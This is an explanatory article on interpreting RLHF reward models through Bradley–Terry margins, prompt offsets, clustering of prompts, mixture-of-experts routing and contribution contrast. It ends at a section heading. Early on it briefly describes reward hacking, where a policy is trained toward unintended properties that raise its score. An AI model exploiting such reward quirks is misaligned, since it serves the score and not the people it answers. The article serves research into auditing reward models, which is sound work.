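# Explaining reward models by clustering prompts and responses

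## What a reward model learns and what there is to explain

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how good the response is. Developers of AI assistants train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system chose the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then adjust a language model, called the policy, so that its responses receive higher rewards. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

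A reward doesn't show why a response received it. A reward of 3.2 might reflect a correct answer, a long one, a tidy list of bullet points or a response that agreed with the user. The difference matters because training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score, including properties that nobody meant to reward, a problem known as reward hacking. Explaining a reward model means finding out which properties of a response change its score, in which direction, and on which kinds of prompt. Since a reward model may score millions of texts, researchers often begin by grouping prompts and responses and examining the rewards in each group. This only works if they know which comparisons between rewards are meaningful, because many of the obvious comparisons are not.

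### How developers build and train one

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to build a reward model, which starts from an existing language model. The language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token. Its last layer normally uses the hidden state to predict the next token. To make a reward model, the developer adds a small linear head, which computes the reward, a single number, as a weighted sum of the hidden state at the final token. The prompt and response can therefore affect the reward only through that hidden state.

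The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) also covers generative reward models, which write a critique, and semi-scalar ones, which give a critique and a number. Scalar reward models remain the most common, and they most need an outside explanation because they produce no text.

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt x, a response that the rater chose, and one that the rater rejected. Human comparisons are expensive, so developers increasingly have a strong language model do the judging. To turn such choices into scores they rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is exp(r), where r is its reward, the formula becomes

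P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose response A has a reward of 2.0 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference, called the margin, is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a rater would choose A about 82 times in 100. The training loss for a pair is −log σ(margin), where the margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The loss here is about 0.20 if the rater chose A and about 1.70 if the rater chose B. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by pushing each pair's margin up, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rater making the opposite choice. If the rater chose A, that probability is 0.18. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin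 therefore have little effect on training.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if a dataset's creators draw the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt independently, the ideal reward for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the chosen responses to its frequency among the rejected ones. For example, if a prompt has only two possible answers, and the short one makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected, the short answer gets a reward of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and the long one gets about −0.41. The difference of 0.81 implies that the short answer wins 69% of direct comparisons. Counting the pairs that contain one short and one long answer gives the same percentage.

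The reward summarizes a particular set of choices by raters rather than measuring quality by an independent standard. Training doesn't distinguish the raters' habits from their good judgement, so the reward reflects both.

The Bradley–Terry form can also be wrong for the data. Raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest set of Bradley–Terry probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. In a synthetic test with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted preference probabilities was about 0.03 when the data fitted the model and about 0.07 when they did not. They suspect problems particularly in datasets whose creators produce the chosen response by editing the rejected one, which breaks the independence condition. In such cases, even a perfectly accurate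 explanation of the reward model can misdescribe the raters.

### The prompt offset

The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Take any function f(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and add it to every reward:

[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

Adding f to the reward leaves the margin, the predicted probability and the loss unchanged for every pair in the dataset, even if f takes a different value for every prompt. The added amount is the prompt offset, and preference training leaves it undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the same result as an arbitrary zero level of the reward for each prompt.

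Comparing average rewards across prompts can easily mislead. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a medical question 5.0 and 4.0, and two poems on a requested subject 1.0 and −2.0. The averages are 4.5 for the medical answers and −0.5 for the poems. Subtracting 6 from every reward for the medical prompt and adding 3 to every reward for the poetry prompt changes the averages to −1.5 and 2.5. The poems now have the higher average, although the difference in reward between the two responses to each prompt is the same as before.

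| Response | Original reward | Reward with other offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answer A | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Medical answer B | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Medical average | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Poem A | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Poem B | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| Poetry average | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Poetry is now ahead by four points, yet both columns have the same training loss, and no preference pair could favour one column over the other. The columns share only the margins, which are 1.0 between the medical answers and 3.0 between the poems, or predicted win rates of 73% and 95%. The larger margin means only that the model separates these two poems more sharply than these two medical answers, perhaps because one of the poems was bad.

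The offset is an instance of a more general problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward partially identifiable when several different rewards fit the data equally well, however much data there is. The paper studies agents that act step by step and works out, for each kind of data, exactly which changes to the reward would not affect the data. One theorem covers noisy comparisons, of the Bradley–Terry kind, between whole courses of action, including those that begin in different states. Leaving aside situations that can never arise, these comparisons determine the total reward of every course of action up to one shared constant. In a preference dataset the starting state is the prompt, and labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, so the same reasoning leaves one free constant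 for each prompt.

In their results, the size of a margin can be recovered only because labellers are assumed to disagree with the score more often when two items are close. If labellers never erred, the comparisons would show only the order of the items, and the two margins in the example could just as well be 3.0 and 1.0. Real labellers do err, but their errors don't follow the assumed formula exactly, and a real dataset seldom has many judgements of the same pair, so the sign of a margin is safer evidence than its size.

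Whether the free offset does harm depends on what the reward is used for, as Skalse and colleagues note about ambiguity in general. It often does no harm in training a policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several responses to one prompt and standardises their rewards within that group, so a shift common to all of them cancels. But Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, wanted to compare a policy's responses to two versions of a prompt, one about a woman and one about a man, and the average rewards under the two prompts are not on a common scale. They rewrote the gendered words and scored both sets of responses under the same prompt, so that any offset applied equally to both. Other researchers can do the same to compare responses to different prompts, as long as the prompts are close enough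 for each response to make sense under the other prompt.

The offset may be largely arbitrary, but it also carries some information about response quality. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variation in reward lies between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six open reward models and about zero for the human ratings. In the older HelpSteer set, human ratings do differ between prompts, and there each model picked the best 30% of responses from the whole pool. Subtracting a baseline for each prompt first (the average reward of a dozen separately generated responses) made all six models pick worse responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop was in a model trained only on preference pairs, whose loss function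 does not constrain the offset.

The networks evidently learned something useful about the level of quality at each prompt, although nothing in training directly pushed them to. This still doesn't make the topic averages evidence of a preference for medicine. Where the raw scores helped, it was because they tracked how well the available responses had served each prompt, which is a fact about the responses. On HelpSteer2, most of the variation in level between prompts matched nothing in the ratings. The two situations can't be told apart from the scores alone, so an average of raw rewards over a topic supports no conclusion without outside ratings. Some developers instead train by regression on absolute ratings, and that loss does penalise a wrong level for a prompt.

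### One comparison, or the whole model

People who ask why a reward model gave a certain score may want a local or a global explanation. A local explanation concerns a single case, for example, that one response beat another because it included a worked example. A global explanation concerns the model over all the inputs of interest, for example, that worked examples raise the reward by about a certain amount on most prompts. Neither follows from the other. A worked example may decide one comparison even though worked examples have no effect on the reward nearly everywhere else. Conversely, suppose that bullet points add 1.0 to the reward of answers to how-to questions and subtract 1.0 from the reward of letters of condolence. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the global effect is zero, which describes none of the cases well. Explanations of groups of prompts fall between the two levels,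 and this is the main reason to look for groups.

An explanation can also address either a reward model's behaviour or its internals. A behavioural explanation predicts the output from properties of the input, and testing it only requires running the model. An explanation of internals identifies what the network computes to produce the output, for instance which directions in the hidden state respond to which properties (sparse autoencoders are a current tool for this). Internals matter even though the policy only receives the score, because two different computations can agree on every input in a sample and differ on the next one. Early work on learned rewards found a clear example of this.

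### Early work in games and gridworlds

That work came before reward models for chat assistants were widespread, and it dealt with agents in small simulated environments. In 2019, Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted a simple decision tree to a reward function and compared how features ranked in importance for single predictions with how they ranked overall. They took agreement between the two rankings as a reason to trust the explanation. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, objected that the simplified model may lack the faults an auditor is looking for, and examined the learned networks directly.

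Michaud and colleagues mainly used saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. In one gridworld, an agent on an 11 × 11 board had to reach a goal square that appeared in one of two corners. The true reward was 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. A correct rule has to use both the board before the move, which shows where the goal is, and the board after it, which shows whether the agent now covers that square. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the board after the move. They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, outputting 0 if a goal square is visible anywhere and 1 otherwise, since an agent that has arrived hides the goal from view.

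They then built boards by hand to check the guess. When they deleted the goal, the predicted reward was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they put two goals on the board and the agent on one of them, it was close to 0. The shortcut and the true rule had given the same rewards on ordinary boards. The network had learned from exact reward values rather than noisy human choices, so noisy data can't explain these errors.

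A second case came from Atari games. The learned reward depended mostly on the score display at the edge of the screen in Seaquest and on the ball in Breakout. They differed because Seaquest updates the displayed score at the moment of the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later, too late for the network to use.

Saliency maps were much less informative about what an agent would do. In a gridworld with goals in both corners, the shortcut gave very inaccurate rewards, but agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest, the predicted rewards became noisy once the score display was removed, but an agent trained on them still reached a return of 540, compared with 712 with the display in place. Saliency maps can't be used to distinguish changes in a reward that alter the best behaviour from changes that don't. Michaud and colleagues point out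 that some large changes, such as doubling every value, leave the best behaviour the same, while a small change that swaps the best option with the second best alters it.

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) reasoned that if many rewards lead to the same behaviour, a researcher can plot whichever is easiest to read. They searched among rewards that differ only by potential shaping, a change that adds an amount for the state the agent enters and subtracts an amount for the state it leaves. Over a whole episode these amounts cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Among these rewards, they looked for the one with the most values near zero, or the one that changes most smoothly over time. In gridworlds where they had added complicated shaping to a simple reward, the search recovered something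 close to the original.

The method did less well on rewards learned from comparisons. The gridworld pictures stayed noisy, but the curves for a task with a car on a hill became considerably simpler. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise in the hill task most likely reflects actual errors in the learned reward.

The leftover term for the starting state is the same thing as a prompt offset in a chat reward model. Replacing the chat model's raw rewards with margins does roughly what this preprocessing does for a gridworld, which is to remove a part of the reward that doesn't affect which response wins. But a gridworld reward fits on one page, where a reader can see the pattern, while fifty thousand prompts and responses have to be laid out some other way.

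### Embeddings and clusters

Clustering texts usually starts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a language model computes for a text. The model is trained so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. "How do I treat a burn?" and "What helps after a scald?" share almost no words, but a good embedding model puts them close together. Closeness can be measured by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two embeddings or by the angle between them, which ignores their overall size. The choice of embedding model matters at least as much as the choice of measure. If the model mostly encodes topic, two medical answers will be close together even when one is curt and the other kind, and later steps can't recover a difference that the embeddings leave out.

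Clustering automatically sorts such points into groups whose members lie closer to one another than to other points. Different algorithms use different definitions of a group.

In k-means, the analyst chooses the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This works well for compact, roundish groups of similar spread. The algorithm tends to split long, thin groups, and it may split a very large group while merging two small ones. Different starting centres can also produce different groups.

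Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each text in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. This produces a tree in which questions about burns might join other first-aid questions, and then other medical questions. The analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups beforehand, but does have to decide where to cut the tree. The method suits data with groups inside groups, but it never undoes a bad early merge. The results also depend heavily on how the analyst defines the distance between two groups. If it is the distance between their nearest members, a thin chain of intermediate texts can join two largely unrelated topics.

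Density-based methods group points that lie in crowded regions. The analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. The method links each point that has enough neighbours within the radius to those neighbours, and leaves isolated points out of every cluster. Clusters can have any shape. The basic version uses one radius for the whole collection, which assumes that all real clusters are about equally dense. A real but rare kind of prompt may well be left out of every cluster.

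None of these procedures shows that the data contains real groups. The numbers 1 to 8 are evenly spaced, so they have no natural groups, but k-means set to two clusters still splits them into 1 to 4 and 5 to 8. The total squared distance to the centres drops from 42 to 10, which looks like a great improvement. Set to four clusters, k-means returns four pairs, and hierarchical clustering builds a full tree over the same numbers. A density-based method can return a single cluster or none, but on randomly scattered points it will pick out chance clumps if the radius is small enough. Once somebody has read a few texts from each group and labelled it, groups made by arbitrarily dividing a smooth range of prompts look just like real ones.

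## Collecting prompts and grouping them by topic

A researcher first has to decide where to get prompts, because a reward model's average results can differ considerably from one source to another. There are four common sources: the preference data that trained the reward model, logs of real conversations with chatbots, prompts that a language model writes on chosen topics, and the prompts that the policy receives.

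### Where the prompts come from

Preference data are often the easiest to use. Each prompt already has two responses and a rater's choice, so a researcher can check whether the reward model agrees with the raters in each group. The data used to train the model also show which kinds of prompt it had a chance to learn about, but not how it behaves on other kinds. The mix of topics depends on what the dataset's creators could collect. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), for example, comes from Reddit forums on subjects such as cooking, law and science fiction, so it is a poor guide to what people ask a coding assistant. The model's margins will also look more sensible on pairs it was trained on than on new prompts, so pairs that the developer held back from training are safer to use.

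Chat logs contain real users' prompts, but each log covers only one service. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared two public logs with a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. WildChat, collected by offering free access to OpenAI's models, has a large share of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website for comparing chatbots, has more attempts to test what a model can do or will refuse, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Coding was common in all three. A reward model's average behaviour on WildChat therefore depends partly on how it behaves on these Midjourney requests, which may not matter to a developer whose users never make them.

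The prompts used to train the policy matter most for predicting what training will do, since the policy is rewarded only for its responses to them. After release, users' prompts show where the policy's habits will have consequences. Outsiders rarely have access to either set, and developers face privacy limits on reading conversations. Even with full access, the results depend on how conversations are sampled. Tamkin and colleagues sometimes sampled conversations directly and sometimes sampled individual replies, then kept one per conversation. The second method gives long conversations more weight.

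With synthetic prompts, a researcher can generate several hundred examples of a situation that rarely appears in the logs. But the number of prompts on a topic then reflects only how many the researcher chose to generate, so it can't show how common the topic is or how much it should count in an overall average. Synthetic prompts also tend to be tidier than the half-finished questions that people type.

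### Twenty handwritten topics

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used synthetic prompts in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* because they wanted coherent, non-toxic clusters that covered a wide range of uses. They report that such clusters were hard to get from the public logs of WildChat or LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

They wrote 20 one-line topics by hand instead. Some were everyday uses, such as debugging Python or drafting a workplace email. They included others because the responses might be interesting, such as questions about plausible-sounding events that never happened, and requests that look suspicious but are harmless. For each topic, a language model brainstormed n concrete scenarios, and another wrote m prompts for each scenario, for a total of n × m prompts per topic. The scenarios add variety, because a language model asked to write hundreds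 of how-to questions in one go tends to repeat itself. It repeats itself less when asked to write a few about a blocked sink, a few about a job interview, and so on.

With this method, the researcher knows each prompt's group in advance and doesn't have to cluster anything. But the topics cover only what the researchers thought of, and some prompts don't fit their topic. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy print five randomly chosen prompts from the topic of help with common unethical behaviour. Three are about how to cheat in tests or pad a résumé. The other two are about whether public libraries offer free films online and how to stream legally and safely on public Wi-Fi. A good response to a request for help with cheating is very different from a good response to the library question, so an average over the topic mixes two cases that the researcher probably wanted to separate. The three researchers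 also say that their prompts may not match what real users ask.

### Clustering real conversations

Anthropic built the Clio system to study how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. It is a well-documented procedure for sorting many real chats into named groups, though it wasn't made for reward models.

Clio first uses a small language model to summarise each conversation in a sentence or two by answering a fixed question, such as what the user was asking for. It then embeds each summary and runs k-means on the embeddings. The choice of question determines which conversations count as similar. Two requests for a cover letter end up close together if the question is about the task, but if it is about the user's prompting style, a curt request for a cover letter may be closer to a curt request for a recipe than to another cover letter request.

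The number of clusters, k, depends on the size of the dataset and can reach many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the exact values, because someone planning coordinated abuse could use them to work out how much traffic would be too little to form its own cluster. They think conversations form a continuous range rather than well-separated groups, but found that k-means still picks out neighbourhoods in it surprisingly well.

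A larger language model then names each cluster. It gets 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries from outside it that lie closest to its centre, and it must choose a name that fits the first set but not the second. Without the outside examples, a cluster about debugging web servers might well be named "help with programming", which would fit dozens of other clusters too. Clio also groups the clusters into broader categories, and groups those into still broader ones. To protect privacy, it drops clusters with few users or few conversations, so rare kinds of prompt are missing from the result. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 chats per cluster as an example.

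Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. They reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments by hand and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. They also generated 19,476 conversations in 15 languages from 20 known categories, and Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% expected from random guessing.

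The 94% comes from favourable conditions. A language model had written each conversation to fit one category, and Clio chose from the list of 20 categories at the last step. When Clio had to create the top-level categories itself, it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Something similar happened with real conversations from WildChat, where a question about metaphysics and one about GPU use while fine-tuning a language model went into different small clusters but the same top-level category, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An average reward effect for that category would be almost impossible to interpret, so the lower levels of the tree are usually the useful ones for work on reward models.

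Anthropic has used Clio to check another kind of scoring model, its safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged with an average concern score from Claude, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two correlated at 0.71, and the clusters where they diverged showed where the classifiers made mistakes. For example, the classifiers often flagged harmless talk about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Researchers can look for a reward model's oddities in the same way, but raw rewards, unlike flag rates, can't be compared directly across clusters.

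### From clusters to margins

The researcher adapts this procedure to a reward model by embedding only the prompts, or summaries of them. If the embedding also included the responses, two responses to the same prompt could fall into different groups, and the prompt offset would no longer cancel.

The researcher then chooses a number of groups, k, and clusters the prompts. There is no correct value of k. Standard statistics for choosing it favour compact clusters, but the reward model may not behave consistently within a compact cluster. More groups separate more kinds of prompt but leave fewer prompts in each, so the averages get noisier. It makes sense to repeat the analysis with several values of k and different starting centres, and to trust only the findings that recur. Next, the researcher reads a random sample of prompts from each group. The prompts nearest the centre are the most alike,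 so reading only those would make the group look more uniform than it is.

Only then do the rewards come in. Suppose the question is whether the reward model likes lists. For each prompt x, the researcher needs one response with a list and one without, as similar as possible in other respects, and computes the margin

m(x) = r(x, with list) − r(x, without list).

The effect of lists in group g is the average of m(x) over the prompts in the group:

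M(g) = (1/n) Σ m(x), where n is the number of prompts in g.

If a prompt has several such pairs, the researcher averages them first so that every prompt counts once. The prompt offset cancels within each m(x), so the researcher can compare groups. The overall effect is the average of the group effects, weighted by each group's share of the prompts.

Opposite effects can cancel in that last step, as in the earlier example of bullet points. Suppose lists add 1.5 to the reward on how-to prompts, which make up 20% of the traffic, and subtract 0.4 on everything else. The overall effect is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02. But a policy can easily distinguish how-to prompts from others, so training would push it towards lists on how-to prompts and away from them on the rest.

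The overall figure also moves with the mix of prompts, although nothing about the reward model has changed:

| Share of how-to prompts | Overall effect of lists |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.21 |
| 20% | −0.02 |
| 30% | +0.17 |
| 50% | +0.55 |

Two researchers who took their prompts from different logs could report opposite signs for the same model, even if neither made a calculation error.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found a real case of this kind in Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they wrote. They measured its preference for seven kinds of formatting, including bold text, lists and emojis, by having three language models rewrite responses to add or remove each one. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of instruction-tuning and preference datasets, the reward model favoured only bold text. On 64 synthetic prompts from the how-to topic, it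 favoured bold text and also strongly favoured lists. This is one reason they searched for biases separately in each topic.

The two samples differ in source as well as topic. One came from existing datasets and the other from a language model, so the wording of the synthetic prompts might explain some of the gap. Measuring the preference for lists on just the how-to questions in the broad mixture would settle this. A preference for lists in how-to answers also needn't be a fault, since many people like numbered steps when they are trying to fix something. The grouping shows where the preference applies, but finding out whether people share it requires ratings from people or from a judge.

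### Reward models that learn their own groups

All of these groups come from outside the reward model, either from a list of topics or from an embedding model that wasn't trained to predict rewards, so their boundaries may not match the places where the reward model's behaviour changes. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) reward model instead learns a grouping of prompts from the preference data during training.

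Such a model has several scoring heads, called experts, and a small network called the router. The router takes the prompt and gives each of the K experts a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum of the experts' scores:

r(x, y) = Σ πₖ(x) rₖ(x, y), summed over the experts k = 1, …, K,

where πₖ(x) is the weight of expert k on prompt x, and rₖ(x, y) is that expert's score for response y. The weights amount to a soft grouping. K-means puts each prompt in exactly one cluster, while a router can give a prompt 80% to one expert and 20% to another.

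Since the router never sees the response, the weights are the same for both responses to a prompt, and the margin splits neatly into one part per expert:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = Σ πₖ(x) [rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)].

If expert 1 has a weight of 0.8 and scores A 1.0 higher than B, and expert 2 has a weight of 0.2 and scores B 2.0 higher than A, the margin is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 in favour of A.

The preference loss alone gives the experts little reason to specialise. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that conventional MoE reward models spread the weights almost evenly over the experts on every prompt, and the experts largely agreed with one another. A grouping in which every prompt belongs equally to every group explains nothing. They kept the same architecture and added three penalties to the loss:

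- A sparsity penalty pushes each prompt's weight onto few experts. It uses the entropy of the weights, −Σ πₖ log πₖ, divided by log K, which is 1 if all the experts have equal weight and 0 if one expert has all of it.
- A balance penalty does the reverse for the average weights over a batch of prompts. Without it, the model could satisfy the sparsity penalty by sending every prompt to the same expert.
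- A diversity penalty grows with the squared correlation between the margins of each pair of experts, so that experts don't all learn the same preferences.

They tested this sparse version on SHP, where each post comes from a known forum. They sorted 16 forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) and trained the model with five experts, without showing it the categories. Scaled entropy averaged 0.157, compared with 0.996 for the conventional version. To check whether each expert's prompts had anything in common, they took the 50 test prompts on which it had the highest weight and counted how many came from its main category. The average was 84.8% for the sparse model and 60.8% for the conventional one. The conventional model's score is less impressive than it looks, because 41% of the test prompts were academic, so an expert with 50 random prompts would have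 scored about 41%. The sparse experts covered all four categories.

The weights for individual prompts are easy to interpret. A question about why an atomic shell holds at most 18 electrons received a weight of 0.967 on one academic expert, and a question about Eastern and Western philosophy received 0.777 on another. This split between science and humanities isn't in the four categories. A question about whether crushing garlic ten minutes before cooking causes a chemical reaction received 0.877 on the cooking expert and 0.123 on the science expert.

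This made the model less accurate. It agreed with the raters on 70.2% of the SHP pairs, compared with 72.9% for the conventional MoE and 70.7% for a plain reward model with one head. On a larger and more varied collection of preference pairs, a version with 20 experts lost about one point of accuracy.

Nobody knew the true categories in that larger collection, so Wang, Mu and colleagues had a language model describe each expert from the 20 prompts with the highest weights. The descriptions included competitive mathematics problems, requests to summarise a text, and requests for help with illegal or harmful activities. A second language model then judged whether other prompts fitted the descriptions. Its judgements correlated with the routing weights at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.29 for the conventional version. The higher correlation is still weak, so a reader who relies only on a description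 such as "competitive mathematics" will often be wrong about which prompts that expert gets.

Wang, Mu and colleagues froze an existing reward model and trained a new router and new experts on its hidden states. The result is a new reward model with its own scores. Its groups may suggest which prompts to examine in the original model, but they don't show how the original treats those prompts.

### What an expert receives and how it judges

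A routing weight depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for the better response and the worse one and can't show which the expert prefers. Knowing that an expert receives most of the cooking questions doesn't show whether it rewards links to recipes, personal anecdotes or short answers. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) raised this objection to their own method two months after publishing it.

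The earlier experiments had given some evidence that the experts do judge differently. One used a dataset in which the preferred response changes with the criterion, such as clarity or creativity. For each criterion, the researchers used the experts' highest-weighted prompts to identify the one that specialised in it, then raised its weight by hand. With all the weight on that expert, the model chose correctly on over 60% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. But raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices. The experts clearly had different preferences, but the prompts they received only partly indicated what those were. On SHP, too, the most accurate expert for an academic or professional question often didn't have the highest weight.

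Their new method, Contribution-Contrast (CoCo), uses the terms of the margin formula. For a pair with chosen response y₊ and rejected response y₋, the contribution contrast of expert k is

Δcₖ = πₖ(x) [rₖ(x, y₊) − rₖ(x, y₋)].

The sign shows which response the expert supports, and the absolute value |Δcₖ| shows how much it adds to or takes from the model's margin. An expert can have a small contribution because it gets little weight on the prompt or because it scores both responses about the same. Here is how three made-up pairs would rank for one expert:

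| Pair | Routing weight | Score difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 |

Ranking by routing weight puts pair 1 first, although the expert gives its two responses nearly equal scores. Ranking by score difference puts pair 2 first, where the scores are far apart but the expert has very little routing weight. CoCo ranks by contribution, which puts pair 3 first. For each expert, it takes the ten pairs with the largest contributions and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. The language model is shown both responses in each pair and told which one the expert scored higher.

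CoCo's descriptions are noticeably more useful for explaining a score than those based on routing weights or score differences. On Reddit data, routing weights produced descriptions of prompts, such as people seeking practical next steps in a legal or medical problem. Score differences produced descriptions of responses without any context, and several of these repeated nearly the same point about detailed, concrete answers. CoCo produced descriptions like "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps", which include both a kind of prompt and what the expert rewards there.

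Wang, Mu and colleagues compared the three ways of selecting examples on the same trained model. They looked at the top-ranked pairs for each expert, averaging over cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 10%, and measured how often the expert and the full model preferred the same response. They also measured how often removing the expert changed the model's choice, how often the expert agreed with the human raters, and how much more accurate it was than the other experts.

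| Pairs selected by | Agreement with full model (%) | Choice changes on removal (%) | Expert accuracy (%) | Advantage over other experts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.86 | 8.29 | 64.24 | 1.21 |
| Score difference | 85.59 | 7.51 | 64.92 | 6.58 |
| Contribution (CoCo) | 93.44 | 7.94 | 78.93 | 6.21 |

CoCo has a clear lead on agreement, partly because of how it picks pairs. The model's margin is the sum of the experts' contributions, so a large contribution from one expert tends to determine the margin's sign. Picking pairs with such a contribution therefore favours pairs on which that expert and the model agree. High agreement can also mean very little, as the researchers point out. When they trained a model without any of the three penalties, agreement rose to 99.79% because the experts had all learned nearly the same preferences, and removing one expert changed the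 model's choice on only 0.02% of the pairs. Removing an expert tests more directly whether it matters to the decision, and on that test the three methods are close, with routing weights slightly ahead.

The model in this comparison also suited CoCo, since its training had applied the sparsity, balance and diversity penalties to the contributions instead of the routing weights. With the penalties on the routing weights, agreement was 57.61% for pairs selected by routing weight and 64.49% for pairs selected by CoCo. With the penalties on the score differences, it was 62.20% for pairs selected by score difference and 61.71% for pairs selected by CoCo. Most of the improvement to 93% therefore came from training the model in a way that made its contributions easy to separate, and a researcher who applies CoCo to somebody else's MoE shouldn't expect agreement close to that. A reward model with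 a single head has no separate contributions to rank, so the researcher has to work from the responses themselves.

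## Grouping responses and the differences between them

The obvious method of embedding the responses, clustering them and comparing the rewards in each cluster tends to sort the responses by topic again.

A made-up embedding with just two numbers, one for topic and one for formality, shows how this happens:

| Response | Embedding (topic, formality) |
|---|---|
| Formal medical answer | (10, 1) |
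| Casual medical answer | (10, 0) |
| Formal cooking answer | (0, 1) |
| Casual cooking answer | (0, 0) |

The two medical answers are 1 apart, while the two formal answers are 10 apart. K-means with two clusters therefore separates medicine from cooking, which gives a total squared distance to the cluster centres of 1, compared with 100 for separating formal from casual. A researcher could not use these clusters to find out whether the reward model scores formal answers higher. The prompt offset would also make the clusters' average rewards hard to compare.

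Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's within each pair avoids this problem, because whatever the two responses have in common cancels out. The difference vector is (10, 1) − (10, 0) = (0, 1) for the medical pair and (0, 1) − (0, 0) = (0, 1) for the cooking pair. The two vectors are identical, so any clustering method puts them together.

Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's does not always remove the influence of topic. Making a medical answer more formal may move its embedding in a somewhat different direction from making a recipe more formal, and two responses to an open question can differ in subject matter. A difference vector also contains little information about the prompt. A group of pairs that differ in formality can include both job applications and jokes, and a reward model may well treat formality differently in the two. Difference vectors therefore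 work best alongside the prompt groups.

### The order of a pair

The example subtracts the casual answer from the formal one both times. In most datasets, the order of the two responses is arbitrary. If the dataset lists the cooking pair the other way round, its difference vector becomes (0, −1), the opposite of (0, 1). A clustering algorithm then separates the two pairs even though they differ in the same way, and their vectors average to zero.

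One fix is to always subtract the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's. Every difference then points towards what the raters liked, which makes the clusters easy to read. But the groups now depend on the raters' choices, so the researcher can't treat those choices as a separate outcome to predict from the groups. An attribute that raters prefer half the time also ends up split between two opposite clusters. Subtracting the lower-reward response from the higher-reward one causes the same problems with the reward model's choices.

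The researcher can instead order the responses by something unrelated to preference, such as length, and subtract the shorter response from the longer one. If one response is an edited version of the other, subtracting the original from the edit is the natural choice. Alternatively, the clustering algorithm can treat a vector and its opposite as the same, and the researcher can work out afterwards which response has the attribute.

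One can also leave the order random and describe each pair with signed numbers, where a positive number means response A has more of some attribute and a negative number means B does. Swapping the responses reverses both the signs and whether A or B won, so the relationship between the attribute and winning stays the same.

### Several features for each pair

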